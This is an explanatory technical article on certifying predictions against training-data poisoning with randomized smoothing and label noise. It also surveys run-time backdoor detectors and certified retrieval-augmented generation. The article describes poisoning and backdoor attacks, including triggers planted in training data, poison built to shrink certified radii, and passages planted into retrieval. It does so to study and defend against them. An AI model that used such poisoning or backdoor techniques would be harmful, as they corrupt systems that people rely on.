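# Certified robustness to data poisoning through randomized smoothing and noisy training

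## What does it mean to certify a prediction against poisoned training data?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters or adds training examples so that the trained model behaves in a way its developers did not intend. In federated learning, where many devices train one model together, the attacker can instead send corrupted model updates. Research on certified robustness to poisoning looks for proofs that a bounded amount of such tampering could not have changed a given prediction. Many of these proofs rely on randomness. The defender adds noise to the training set or the training process, trains many models, and takes the majority vote of their predictions. If the majority is large enough, no small change to the data can overturn it.

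Large training sets come from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, where anyone can leave corrupted files for a data-collecting bot to find (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*). NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists several real poisoning cases, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew in 2016 after less than 24 hours of conversation with Twitter users. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For attacks like this one, a guarantee against a given number of poisoned documents is more informative to a defender than one against a percentage of the training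 data.

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes only the labels. For example, a user can attack a spam filter by reporting legitimate emails as spam and marking spam as harmless. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes the examples, but their labels still look right. One method, feature collision, slightly adjusts the pixels of ordinary images of one class, such as dogs, until a network's internal representation of them is close to its representation of one chosen picture of a fish. A model trained on these images tends to classify that fish as a dog, even though a person checking the training labels would find nothing wrong.

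A backdoor attack alters both the training data and the test input. The attacker places a pattern, called the trigger, on some training images and usually gives them a label they choose. The trained model performs normally unless the input contains the trigger. The survey describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a small yellow sticker made a classifier classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

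Developers usually judge a defence by running known attacks against it, but a defence that stops those attacks can still fail against new ones. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed this for filters that discard anomalous training points. Existing attacks had failed against these filters, but the paper introduced attacks designed to evade them, for instance by placing poisoned points so close together that each looked normal beside its neighbours. With 3% poisoned data, the new attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% despite the filters.

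A certificate is a proof that a given prediction would be the same under every poisoning attack up to a certain size, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. This size limit is called the certified radius, and it must be stated with a unit, such as flipped labels, changed examples or total pixel change. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate at that radius.

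Most certification methods are sound but incomplete. Whatever they certify is true, but they may fail to certify a prediction that no attack could change. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes its own certificates this way, and randomized smoothing is also incomplete. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims for both soundness and completeness on standard training procedures.

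### The smoothing argument

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed function $g$ from any function $f$ that takes an input $z$ and returns a class. To compute $g(z)$, we run $f$ many times, adding new random noise to $z$ each time, and return the class that $f$ returned most often. The vote share $p$ of a class is the probability that $f$ returns it under the noise.

Suppose an attacker moves the input from $z$ to $z+s$. If the shift $s$ is small relative to the noise, the distributions of noisy copies of $z$ and $z+s$ mostly overlap, so $f$ receives much the same inputs as before and the vote can change only slightly. The proof must bound this change.

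Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the exact bound for Gaussian noise. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, and $f$ returns A with probability $p$, above one half, on noisy copies of $z$. The defender knows nothing else about $f$, and so has to assume the worst function consistent with $p$, which returns A on a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $z$ and on as few as possible of the noisy copies of the altered input.

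This problem is equivalent to one in hypothesis testing that the Neyman-Pearson lemma solved in 1933. A tester receives a single noisy point and must judge whether it came from the cloud around $z$ or the one around $z+s$. The best strategy is to rank all points by how much likelier they are under the first cloud than under the second, then answer "first" from the top of the ranking down until the quota $p$ is full. For two round Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ranking depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of $s$. The worst possible $f$ therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to $s$, with A on the near side and B beyond it.

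One-dimensional arithmetic does the rest. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. The cut leaves a share $p$ of the first cloud on the near side, so it stands $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations away from $z$. The attacker's shift, of length $\|s\|$ (the square root of the summed squared changes), carries the centre of the cloud $\|s\|/\sigma$ standard deviations towards the cut. The vote share of A after the shift is then at least

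$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|s\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half exactly as long as the expression in brackets is positive, which gives the certified radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $R$ is about 0.64. A shift of 0.3 would leave class A with at least 75% of the vote, and a shift of 0.64 could bring it down to an even split. The radius depends strongly on the margin. At the same noise level, it is about 1.16 for $p = 0.99$ and only 0.13 for $p = 0.6$. For a fixed $p$, $R$ grows with $\sigma$, but more noise also makes the task harder for $f$ and so lowers $p$. With more than two classes, the defender needs a lower bound $p_A$ on the vote share of the top class and an upper bound $p_B$ on that of the runner-up, and the radius becomes $R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$.

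Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because the flat-cut function has those same shares and its prediction changes just beyond $R$. A real $f$ may be more robust than the flat-cut function, but the proof uses only the vote shares, so the method is incomplete, meaning it can fail to certify a prediction that is robust. Using only the vote shares also lets the method work on large neural networks, whose inner workings are too complicated for most other proofs.

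### Estimating the vote share

The defender can't compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it by sampling. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues first runs $f$ on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies, counts how often that class comes up, and turns the count into a lower confidence bound on $p$. If the bound exceeds one half, the procedure puts it into the formula for $R$; otherwise it abstains. Sampling error can make the bound too high with probability at most $\alpha$, which they set to 0.001, so the certificate is wrong with at most that probability.

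The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all $n$ samples give the same prediction, the best available lower bound on $p$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the largest radius the formula can return is about $1.5\sigma$ for 100 samples, $2.5\sigma$ for 1,000 and $3.8\sigma$ for 100,000. This limit is a minor problem when each sample requires only one pass of an image through a network, but it becomes serious when each requires an entire training run.

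An attacker can also try to make the defender abstain. The theorem guarantees that an attacker within the radius cannot change the majority, but the attacker can still push it so close to one half that a defender with a limited number of samples cannot identify it and has to abstain.

### From databases to pixels and back

Smoothing grew out of differential privacy, a framework for computing on databases without exposing the individual records. A randomized algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

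$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, changing one record can barely shift the distribution of outputs, which is close to a robustness guarantee. Suppose $M$ trains a model and returns its prediction on some input, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$. If class B has 10% of the vote, changing any one record can raise its share to at most $e \times 10\%$, or about 27%. If A is the only other class, it therefore keeps its majority.

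In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) applied the definition of differential privacy to a single image, treating the image as the database and its pixels as the records. They added a layer of noise to the network and used the privacy inequality to show that a small change to the pixels could not change the predicted class. Their system, PixelDP, was the first certified defence to scale to a large ImageNet network. Cohen and colleagues then replaced the privacy inequality with the hypothesis-testing argument, which gives a much larger certified radius for the same noise.

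*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) reconnects the two approaches. It argues that the looseness came from describing an algorithm by a single pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$. A full privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$, contains the same information as the hypothesis test.

This early work protected a test image given to an already trained model. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) noticed that the proof holds for any function $f$, including the whole procedure "train a model on dataset $D$, then classify input $x$". Call this procedure $F(D, x)$. To defend against poisoning, one adds noise to $D$ instead of $x$, which stays fixed. Each sample now requires drawing noise for the whole training set,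 training a model on the result, and recording its prediction for $x$. The vote share $p$ is the probability that a model trained this way predicts the class in question. The rest of the argument carries over, with the noise centred on the dataset instead of the image.

If the defender adds Gaussian noise to training images, for example, the dataset becomes one long list of pixel values, and $s$ contains the attacker's changes to all of them. The radius of 0.64 from the worked case then bounds the total change across the entire training set, which restricts the attacker much more than a bound of 0.64 on a single image. The unit of the radius depends on the type of noise, so a defender who flips training labels at random gets a radius measured in flipped labels.

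The obvious difficulty is the amount of computation required. In a plain-language account of the method, *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, Rosenfeld (2020) notes that a meaningful bound takes thousands of samples and calls training a new classifier from scratch for each one "wildly intractable". Much of the later work is about avoiding this computation.

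### What the certificate guarantees

The theorem describes a ball of datasets around the one that the defender used. A defender under attack holds only the poisoned set $D'$ and has never seen the clean set $D$, but the theorem still applies because distance is symmetric. The defender measures the vote on $D'$ and computes a radius $R$ around it. If the attacker's changes amount to less than $R$, then $D$ lies inside that ball, and smoothed training on $D$ would have given the same prediction for $x$. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) states its backdoor certificate in this form, using the vote on the backdoored data to draw a conclusion about the data without the backdoor patterns.

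A certificate covers only the kind of change that the noise matches, so "clean" has a restricted meaning here. Weber and colleagues add noise to the training images but not to the labels, so their comparison set has the attacker's patterns removed but still contains any labels the attacker changed.

The certificate also does not show that the prediction is correct. Rosenfeld observes that if the prediction is wrong, it would have been wrong without the attack. For some decisions, this is still the guarantee people want. For example, an applicant refused a loan could learn that nobody caused the refusal by tampering with the training data within the certified radius, though the model may have misjudged the application on its own.

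The calculation does not measure the size of the actual attack. Suppose an attacker has changed far more than $R$, and 99% of the trained models now vote for the attacker's class. The defender will compute a large radius for a wrong prediction. The certificate is still true, since every dataset within the radius gives that prediction, but the clean dataset lies outside it. For the certificate to be useful, the defender needs some outside reason to believe that the tampering was smaller than $R$, such as a cap on how many examples came from untrusted contributors.

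Rosenfeld and colleagues call such certificates pointwise, because each belongs to one test input. Earlier certified defences against poisoning bounded the average performance over all test inputs, often under assumptions about the data, and could not rule out an attack aimed at one particular input. The pointwise guarantee holds even if the attacker prepares a different poisoned dataset for every test input. A real attacker has to use one dataset for all of them, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. If it is 80% at some radius, any single attack of that size leaves at least 80% of the test predictions correct. The certificate covers only the ensemble's majority vote, so a developer who deploys a single model from the ensemble has no guarantee for its predictions.

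## Why does noise added at inference not protect against poisoned training?

A smoothing certificate covers changes to whatever the defender adds noise to. Inference-time smoothing, the original use, adds noise to the test input of a finished model. Developers who plan to use it usually also add noise during training so that the model learns to classify noisy inputs. This training noise enlarges the certified radius at inference but provides no certificate against poisoning. Training-time smoothing, which takes a vote over many separately trained models, does provide one.

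### A certificate for a poisoned model

The notation $F(D, x)$ means "train on dataset $D$, then classify $x$". Inference-time smoothing keeps $D$ fixed and varies only $x$, so its certificate compares the same trained model's majority predictions at $x$ and at the perturbed input $x+s$. If an attacker replaced $D$ with $D'$ before training, the certificate is true of the model trained on $D'$. It cannot show what a model trained on the clean data would have predicted, because the calculation doesn't involve $D$.

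Cohen and colleagues point out that their theorem holds however the developer trained the underlying classifier, so it applies to a poisoned network as well as to a clean one. Suppose an attacker relabelled enough stop signs that the trained model classifies 99.9% of the noisy copies of a stop sign as speed limit signs. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the defender will certify "speed limit" at a radius of about 1.5.

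Backdoored predictions may even be unusually stable. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, planted a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits by stamping a small square on 600 training images and labelling them all as 7. The model classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and 99.86% of triggered ones as 7. They then blended some test images with 1,000 other digits each, one at a time. The predictions for clean images changed with the blend, but those for triggered images were always 7. These results suggest that a triggered input could easily get a larger certified radius than a clean one, although they don't convert into radii because blending is not Gaussian noise.

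Inference-time smoothing gives some protection against very small triggers. If the smoothed model has a certified radius $R$ at a clean input, a trigger that changes the input by less than $R$ cannot change the prediction, even if the model is poisoned. The radii are too small for this to help much. As Cohen and colleagues explain, a radius of 1.0 covers a change of 255 brightness levels to one pixel, or of 25 levels to each of 100 pixels. Switching a patch of 10 by 10 pixels from black to white in a single colour channel changes the input by 10, and their ImageNet classifiers had a certified accuracy of only 12% at a radius of 3. An attacker who uses a sticker has no reason to make it faint enough to fall within such a radius. Attacks like feature collision do not need a trigger, because they cause the model to misclassify an unaltered test image.

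### Noisy training for a better inference-time radius

A network trained only on clean images is a poor base for inference-time smoothing, which requires it to classify noisy images. In high dimensions, even moderate Gaussian noise makes images look almost nothing like natural ones. Cohen and colleagues therefore added fresh Gaussian noise to the training images, a method called Gaussian augmentation. Two later methods give larger certified radii. SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool the smoothed classifier, and MACER adds a term to the training loss that directly increases the certified radius.

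Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, tested whether an attacker could poison models trained in these three ways. They first tried poison designed against ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, it cut an ordinary model's accuracy on ships from 93% to 0.4%. With Gaussian augmentation, accuracy on ships fell only from 88.8% to 88.4%, and MACER was equally unaffected. These results don't show that noisy training defends against poisoning in general, because this poison was designed against ordinary training.

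Their own attack takes the noisy training into account. The attacker picks a target class and makes small changes to its training images, leaving the labels alone. The aim is to shrink the average certified radius of that class, where misclassified images and abstentions count as zero. This is a bilevel problem, meaning an optimization with another optimization inside it:

$$\min_{u}\ \bar{R}(\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ L(D_{\text{clean}} \cup u;\ \theta).$$

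Here $u$ is the set of poisoned images, $L$ is the loss of the victim's noisy training method, $\theta^*$ is the model this training produces, and $\bar{R}$ is that model's average certified radius on held-out images of the target class. Each pixel of $u$, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by at most $\epsilon$, which was 0.1 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10, so the changes are hard to see.

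To improve $u$, the attacker needs to know how changing a training image would alter the trained model. Computing this exactly requires inverting a huge matrix of second derivatives, so the attack approximately solves a system of linear equations instead. It cycles through a few steps of noisy training, a few steps on the linear system, and one small adjustment to the poisoned images. It periodically restarts the network from random parameters so that the poison doesn't depend on one particular training run. The radius comes from counting votes and has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces each vote with the network's predicted probabilities.

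Mehra and colleagues then trained five models from scratch on the poisoned data for each setting and used Cohen and colleagues' procedure to certify 500 test images of the target class, which was either the digit 8 or ships. The table gives the average certified radius, in total pixel change, after training on clean and on poisoned data.

| Dataset | $\sigma$ | Gaussian augmentation | MACER | SmoothAdv |
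|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 0.90 → 0.33 | 0.92 → 0.43 | 0.90 → 0.67 |
| MNIST | 0.50 | 1.48 → 0.73 | 1.48 → 0.69 | 1.41 → 1.04 |
| MNIST | 0.75 | 1.55 → 0.70 | 1.35 → 1.01 | 1.26 → 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.06 | 0.59 → 0.38 | 0.50 → 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.63 → 0.22 | 0.76 → 0.52 | 0.48 → 0.28 |

Poisoning reduced the certified radius by 25% to 89%. Models trained with Gaussian augmentation lost the most, at least half their radius in every setting. Those trained with SmoothAdv lost about a quarter on MNIST and somewhat less than half on CIFAR-10. Poison made against one training method also worked against the other two, and poison made with a 20-layer network worked on networks of 56 and 110 layers. A simpler attack that blended in a faint image from another class had little effect.

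An analysis of a one-dimensional linear classifier suggests how the attack works. The best poison usually moves every training point of the target class away from the other class by the maximum allowed amount. The decision boundary moves about half as far in the same direction, which brings it closer to the target class's unaltered test points. Something similar seems to happen in deep networks. For CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.25$, an adversarial attack on the smoothed classifier needed an average change of 1.75 to succeed after clean training and only 0.13 after poisoned training. The poisoned models had therefore become fragile, and their small certified radii were accurate.

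Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily high average certified radius, given enough samples. The average also depends heavily on easy images, because raising a vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as raising one from 0 to 0.76. A large fall in the average could therefore mean only that very safe predictions became slightly less safe. This explains part of the result on MNIST, where the average radius with MACER at $\sigma = 0.5$ more than halved but the smoothed model still classified 84% of the 8s correctly, down from 99%. It doesn't explain the worst case on CIFAR-10, where the share of ships classified correctly with Gaussian augmentation at $\sigma = 0.25$ fell from 86% to 27%.

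The attacker in these experiments is also powerful and alters every training image of the target class, about a tenth of the dataset. In a smaller test, Mehra and colleagues changed 500 bird images, 1% of CIFAR-10, with twice the usual $\epsilon$, to weaken the prediction for one chosen bird at a time. Over five birds, the average radius fell from 0.63 to 0.26. They did not attack ImageNet, because the optimization would have required too much computation.

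### Noise that carries a poisoning certificate

Gaussian augmentation closely resembles the training-time smoothing of Weber and colleagues, since both add Gaussian noise to the training images. One difference is that augmentation produces a single model, while Weber and colleagues train $N$ models, each on its own noisy dataset. A single model gives only one vote, which is almost no evidence of how often training on noisy data would lead to the same prediction.

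Augmentation also differs in drawing new noise each time an image comes up. A training run that sees $k$ noisy copies of the same image can in effect average them, which reduces the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, or a tenth of $\sigma$ after 100 passes through the data. Even if a developer trained many augmented models and took a vote, the argument for Gaussian noise would then give only a tenth of the radius for the same vote share.

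Training $N$ models takes a lot of compute, but the developer does it only once. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) notes that the developer can use the same $N$ classifiers for every test input, as long as they divide the permitted error probability $\alpha$ among the inputs. With 1,000 models, dividing an $\alpha$ of 0.001 among 10,000 inputs lowers the largest possible Gaussian radius only modestly, from about $2.5\sigma$ to about $2.1\sigma$.

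| | Inference-time smoothing | Training-time smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| What is randomized | The test input | The training set or the training process |
| Unit of the radius | Change to one test input, such as total pixel change | Change to the whole training set, such as flipped labels, changed examples or total pixel change over all images |
| Models trained | One | $N$, one for each random draw |
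| Cost per query | One pass per noisy copy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 copies and 110 seconds for a certificate from 100,000 | One pass through each of the $N$ stored models |
| What must be trusted | The trained model, and therefore its training data and whoever trained it | The training code and an outside limit on how much of the data an attacker could alter. Also the test input, unless the certificate covers it too |

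### Looking for triggers at run time

Many defences against backdoors also operate at inference, but most try to find or remove the trigger instead of certifying anything. STRIP, the detector that Gao and colleagues built on their blending experiment, superimposes a set of clean images on each incoming input, measures how much the predictions vary, and flags the input if they hardly vary. The defender needs a small set of clean images and the model's output probabilities, but not its parameters or training data. When Gao and colleagues set the threshold to reject 1% of clean inputs, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall.

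This depends on the trigger working on almost any image and surviving heavy blending. Gao and colleagues found that STRIP withstood several trigger variants and one attack designed to manipulate the variation in the predictions, but these tests do not prove that it withstands other attacks. Other detectors use different signs of a trigger. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same, TeCo compares how predictions change under common image corruptions, and SentiNet looks for small regions with a large influence on the prediction. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) also lists CBD, which uses probability bounds to make detection more reliable.

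Purification methods try to destroy the trigger and then classify what is left. Februus cuts out suspicious regions and fills them in, while ZIP reconstructs the whole picture with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) describes ZIP as comparatively computationally demanding at inference, and *SemPurify* (2026) notes that such transformations can alter the details and meaning of a clean image. To limit this damage, TRIM, the method in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), divides the image into regions, tests which ones affect the prediction, and purifies only those. For text, ONION removes each word whose absence makes the sentence much more natural to a language model. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), ONION lowered attack success by over 40% on average and clean accuracy by about 1%. It relies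 on the trigger being a word that looks out of place, so a trigger that reads naturally should get past it.

Run-time detectors have performed poorly in independent tests. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. They also ran some 3,000 experiments, which included tests of two run-time detectors, SCALE-UP and BaDExpert. On CIFAR-100, with 1% of the training data poisoned, attacks still succeeded 62% of the time against SCALE-UP and 74% against BaDExpert. Without any defence, the average success rate over all their attacks, networks and poisoning rates was also about 74%. On ImageNet, SCALE-UP reduced clean accuracy to below 21%, whereas undefended models mostly scored between 64% and 82%. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that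 better tuning would probably have helped some of the defences.

Detectors designed for images may also fail on other kinds of data. *TimeGuard* (2026) applied the detectors STRIP, TeCo and IBD-PSC to backdoored time-series forecasting models. On one dataset, against an attack called BackTime, all three scored between 0.47 and 0.51, where guessing scores 0.5. STRIP took 278 seconds to process 200 samples, compared with 2.5 seconds for the undefended model.

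### Voting over retrieved documents

Some inference-time defences have proofs, but against a different attack. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers a question using passages fetched from a database or the web, and an attacker can plant false passages there without touching the training data. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) split the retrieved passages into separate groups and have the model answer from each group alone. One version of their system, RobustRAG, counts how many of these answers contain each keyword and builds a final answer from the common ones. One malicious passage can therefore change any count by at most one, whatever it contains, which lets them work out the worst final answer an attacker could cause.

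The main experiments allow one malicious passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, the system answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38%. An undefended system scored 69% without an attack and had no certified accuracy. Like smoothing, the method bounds how much an attacker can change a vote, but it uses no random noise. It requires more useful honest passages than malicious ones.

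Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, object that this isolation ignores agreement between documents. Their filter passes each document through a separate language model, measures how it shifts that model's internal state, and discards the outliers. They prove that only clean documents remain if fewer than half are poisoned, the clean ones cluster together, and every poisoned one lies far enough from every clean one. They don't claim that every poisoned document would meet the last condition, and a defender who doesn't know which documents are poisoned can't check it. Xiang and colleagues' certificate is stronger in this respect because it holds for any text the attacker might write.

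Neither guarantee covers a poisoned language model. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) makes the same distinction between corrupted documents and corrupted training data. If the model has a backdoor and the user's question contains the trigger, the trigger is present every time the model answers, whichever passages it receives, so all the votes could be wrong. Inference-time smoothing has the same weakness because one model classifies all the noisy copies.

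### When the model comes from someone else

Only someone who controls the training can use training-time smoothing. A company that downloads a finished model usually can't see its training data, and one that uses a closed model through an online service can't inspect or change the model either. Abad and colleagues cite both cases to explain why defences before or during training are often impractical. For these users, checking inputs at run time may be the only option, and an imperfect detector can still stop some attacks. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) finds run-time defences attractive for this reason, but warns of delays, false alarms and adaptive attackers, and recommends combining these defences with data cleaning or model inspection.

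The person who trained the model may also be the attacker. STRIP's threat model allows for an attacker who has full access to the training data and the network, and who supplies a model that already contains the backdoor. A poisoning certificate assumes an honest developer whose data was partly corrupted, so it doesn't protect against a dishonest supplier, who could train on any data, skip the noise, and report a false radius.

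Inference-time methods are also the right choice when the attack comes at inference. If the training data is trustworthy but test images may be altered, inference-time smoothing gives a certificate from a single model, and training a thousand models on noisy data would not help. Inference-time methods are also the right choice against planted web pages, which an attacker can publish long after training ends.

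## How many flipped labels can label noise certify against?

Rosenfeld and colleagues fully developed training-time smoothing for label-flipping attacks. The defender leaves the training inputs unchanged and flips each training label independently with probability $q$, drawing new flips for every model. The winning class's vote share is $p$, and the certified radius $r$ is measured in labels flipped by the attacker.

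### From label noise to a number of flips

Labels are discrete, so the radius formula for Gaussian noise does not apply. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second. It is zero when the distributions are identical.

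Take two classes and two sets of training labels that differ in $r$ places. Each label gets its own independent noise, so the total divergence is the sum over the labels, and labels on which the sets agree add nothing. Where they disagree, the noisy label is "spam" with probability $1-q$ in one set and $q$ in the other, which adds

$$(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{q} + q\log\frac{q}{1-q} = (1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

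The total is therefore $r(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}$.

To overturn the prediction, the attacker must bring the vote share down from $p$ to one half. Looking only at the vote discards information about the labels, and discarding information can never increase the divergence. The two distributions of noisy labels must therefore be at least as far apart as a fair coin is from a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. That distance is

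$$\tfrac12\log\frac{1/2}{p} + \tfrac12\log\frac{1/2}{1-p} = -\tfrac12\log\big(4p(1-p)\big).$$

The majority is safe as long as $r$ changed labels produce no more divergence than this, which gives the bound

$$r \le \frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

Both logarithms are negative, so the bound is positive. The defender rounds it down to a whole number. With $p = 0.99$ and $q = 0.1$, the bound is 0.92, which certifies no flips. Raising $q$ to 0.4 with the same vote share gives 19.9, which certifies 19 flips.

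| Vote share $p$ | $q = 0.1$ | $q = 0.3$ | $q = 0.4$ | $q = 0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 4 | 19 | 80 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 8 | 34 | 137 |

As with Gaussian noise, heavier label noise certifies against more flipped labels for a given vote share but makes a high vote share harder to reach. Raising $q$ from 0.4 to 0.45 increases the radius from 19 to 80 if $p$ stays at 0.99. If the extra noise lowers $p$ to 0.6, the radius falls to 1. At $q = 0.5$ the labels are pure noise, so the classifiers learn nothing from them.

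The bound is also loose. For $p = 0.99$ and $q = 0.1$, a worst-case calculation like the one for Gaussian noise shows that changing one label can lower the vote share no further than 0.91, so one flip is in fact safe. Two flips could lower it to 0.19. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that this tighter calculation certifies about twice as many flips, but it can require a lot of computation beforehand.

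### Least squares instead of sampling

The bound holds for any classifier training method, including deep learning, but estimating $p$ by sampling severely limits how many flips it can certify. Even if 1,000 trained networks all agree, the lower bound on $p$ is only 0.993 at $\alpha = 0.001$. The formula then certifies one flip at $q = 0.1$ and 22 at $q = 0.4$, where each network has to learn from data with 40% of the labels wrong.

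Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by restricting the classifier. A fixed feature extractor $h$, usually a neural network without its last layer, turns each input into a list of numbers. Training then only fits a linear function of these features to the labels, coded as 0 and 1, by least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on large coefficients. If $X$ is the matrix of training features, the score of a test input $x$ is a weighted sum of the training labels:

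$$\sum_i w_i y_i, \qquad w = X(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} h(x).$$

The classifier predicts class 1 if the score is at least one half. The weights depend on the features but not on the labels, so a new draw of label noise changes only the $y_i$ and requires no retraining.

Under the noise, the score is a sum of independent random terms, and the Chernoff inequality limits how often such a sum can land on the wrong side of one half. For any $t > 0$,

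$$P\Big(\sum_i w_i y_i \le \tfrac12\Big) \le e^{t/2}\prod_i E\big[e^{-t w_i y_i}\big].$$

Each noisy label takes only two values, so the defender can calculate the right-hand side exactly and search for the $t$ that minimizes it. Subtracting this minimum from 1 gives a lower bound on the vote share of class 1, which the defender then plugs into the formula for $r$. The certificate is deterministic, with no sampling error, and the extra computation per prediction grows only linearly with the number of training examples.

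This calculation also makes very light noise useful. In one experiment with 1,800 training labels, Rosenfeld and colleagues set $q = 0.0001$, which flips an average of 0.18 labels per draw. To certify 23 flips at this noise level, the losing class must have less than $10^{-184}$ of the vote. No feasible number of samples could establish a share that small, but the Chernoff bound can if it is computed with high-precision arithmetic.

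These probabilities are tiny because the noise would have to flip many influential labels at once. If an attacker needs $m$ flips to change the plain linear classifier's prediction, the probability that random noise changes it shrinks roughly like $q^m$. For very small $q$, the formula then gives a radius of about $m/2$, which is about half the robustness the linear classifier already had without noise.

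The proof requires the weights to be the same for both sets of labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues set $\lambda$ with a formula that uses the training labels, so an attacker could in principle shift the weights slightly. For a strict guarantee, the developer must choose $\lambda$ without using those labels.

### When the features come from poisoned data

Because only a linear layer is trained, the network cannot adapt its features to the task, and the result depends heavily on how good the fixed features are. The certificate also does not cover the feature extractor $h$. Rosenfeld and colleagues warn that learning features from poisoned labels could reduce accuracy. It would also invalidate the guarantee for the whole training process, because the clean labels would have produced different features and therefore different weights.

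Their experiments avoid this problem. To tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, they learned features from the other eight digits. To tell dogs from fish, they trained a network on ImageNet after removing all images with those labels. For CIFAR-10 they used SimCLR, which learns from images without labels. Learning without labels is safe against an attacker who can change only labels, but not against one who can also alter the images. A downloaded feature extractor could also contain a backdoor that the label certificate would not detect.

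Rosenfeld and colleagues also suggest that their defence covers clean-label poisoning, since altering an image until its features no longer match its label resembles changing the label. The bound does not support this in general, because its proof assumes that the label weights are fixed, and altering a training image changes $X$ and therefore the weight of every label.

### Certified accuracy in practice

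The table shows results for MNIST 1/7, which has 13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7. The first row gives the accuracy of an undefended network under a simple attack that chooses the flips separately for each test image. A better attack could lower these figures. The other rows give certified accuracy.

| | 1 flip | 100 flips | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 2,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
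| Undefended, under attack | 99.0% | 91.6% | 46.7% | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| $q = 0.3$ | 94.0% | 89.2% | 74.7% | 57.3% | 40.9% |
| $q = 0.4$ | 86.6% | 82.5% | 71.5% | 62.8% | 50.7% |
| $q = 0.475$ | 72.9% | 71.2% | 68.7% | 66.7% | 63.8% |

Light noise gives the highest certified accuracy against 100 flipped labels, while heavy noise gives the highest against 2,000, which is 15% of the labels. Without an attack, the smoothed classifier reached 94.5% accuracy, compared with 99.1% for the undefended network. The high certified accuracies against large attacks are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that always answers "1" would score about 50% however many labels were flipped.

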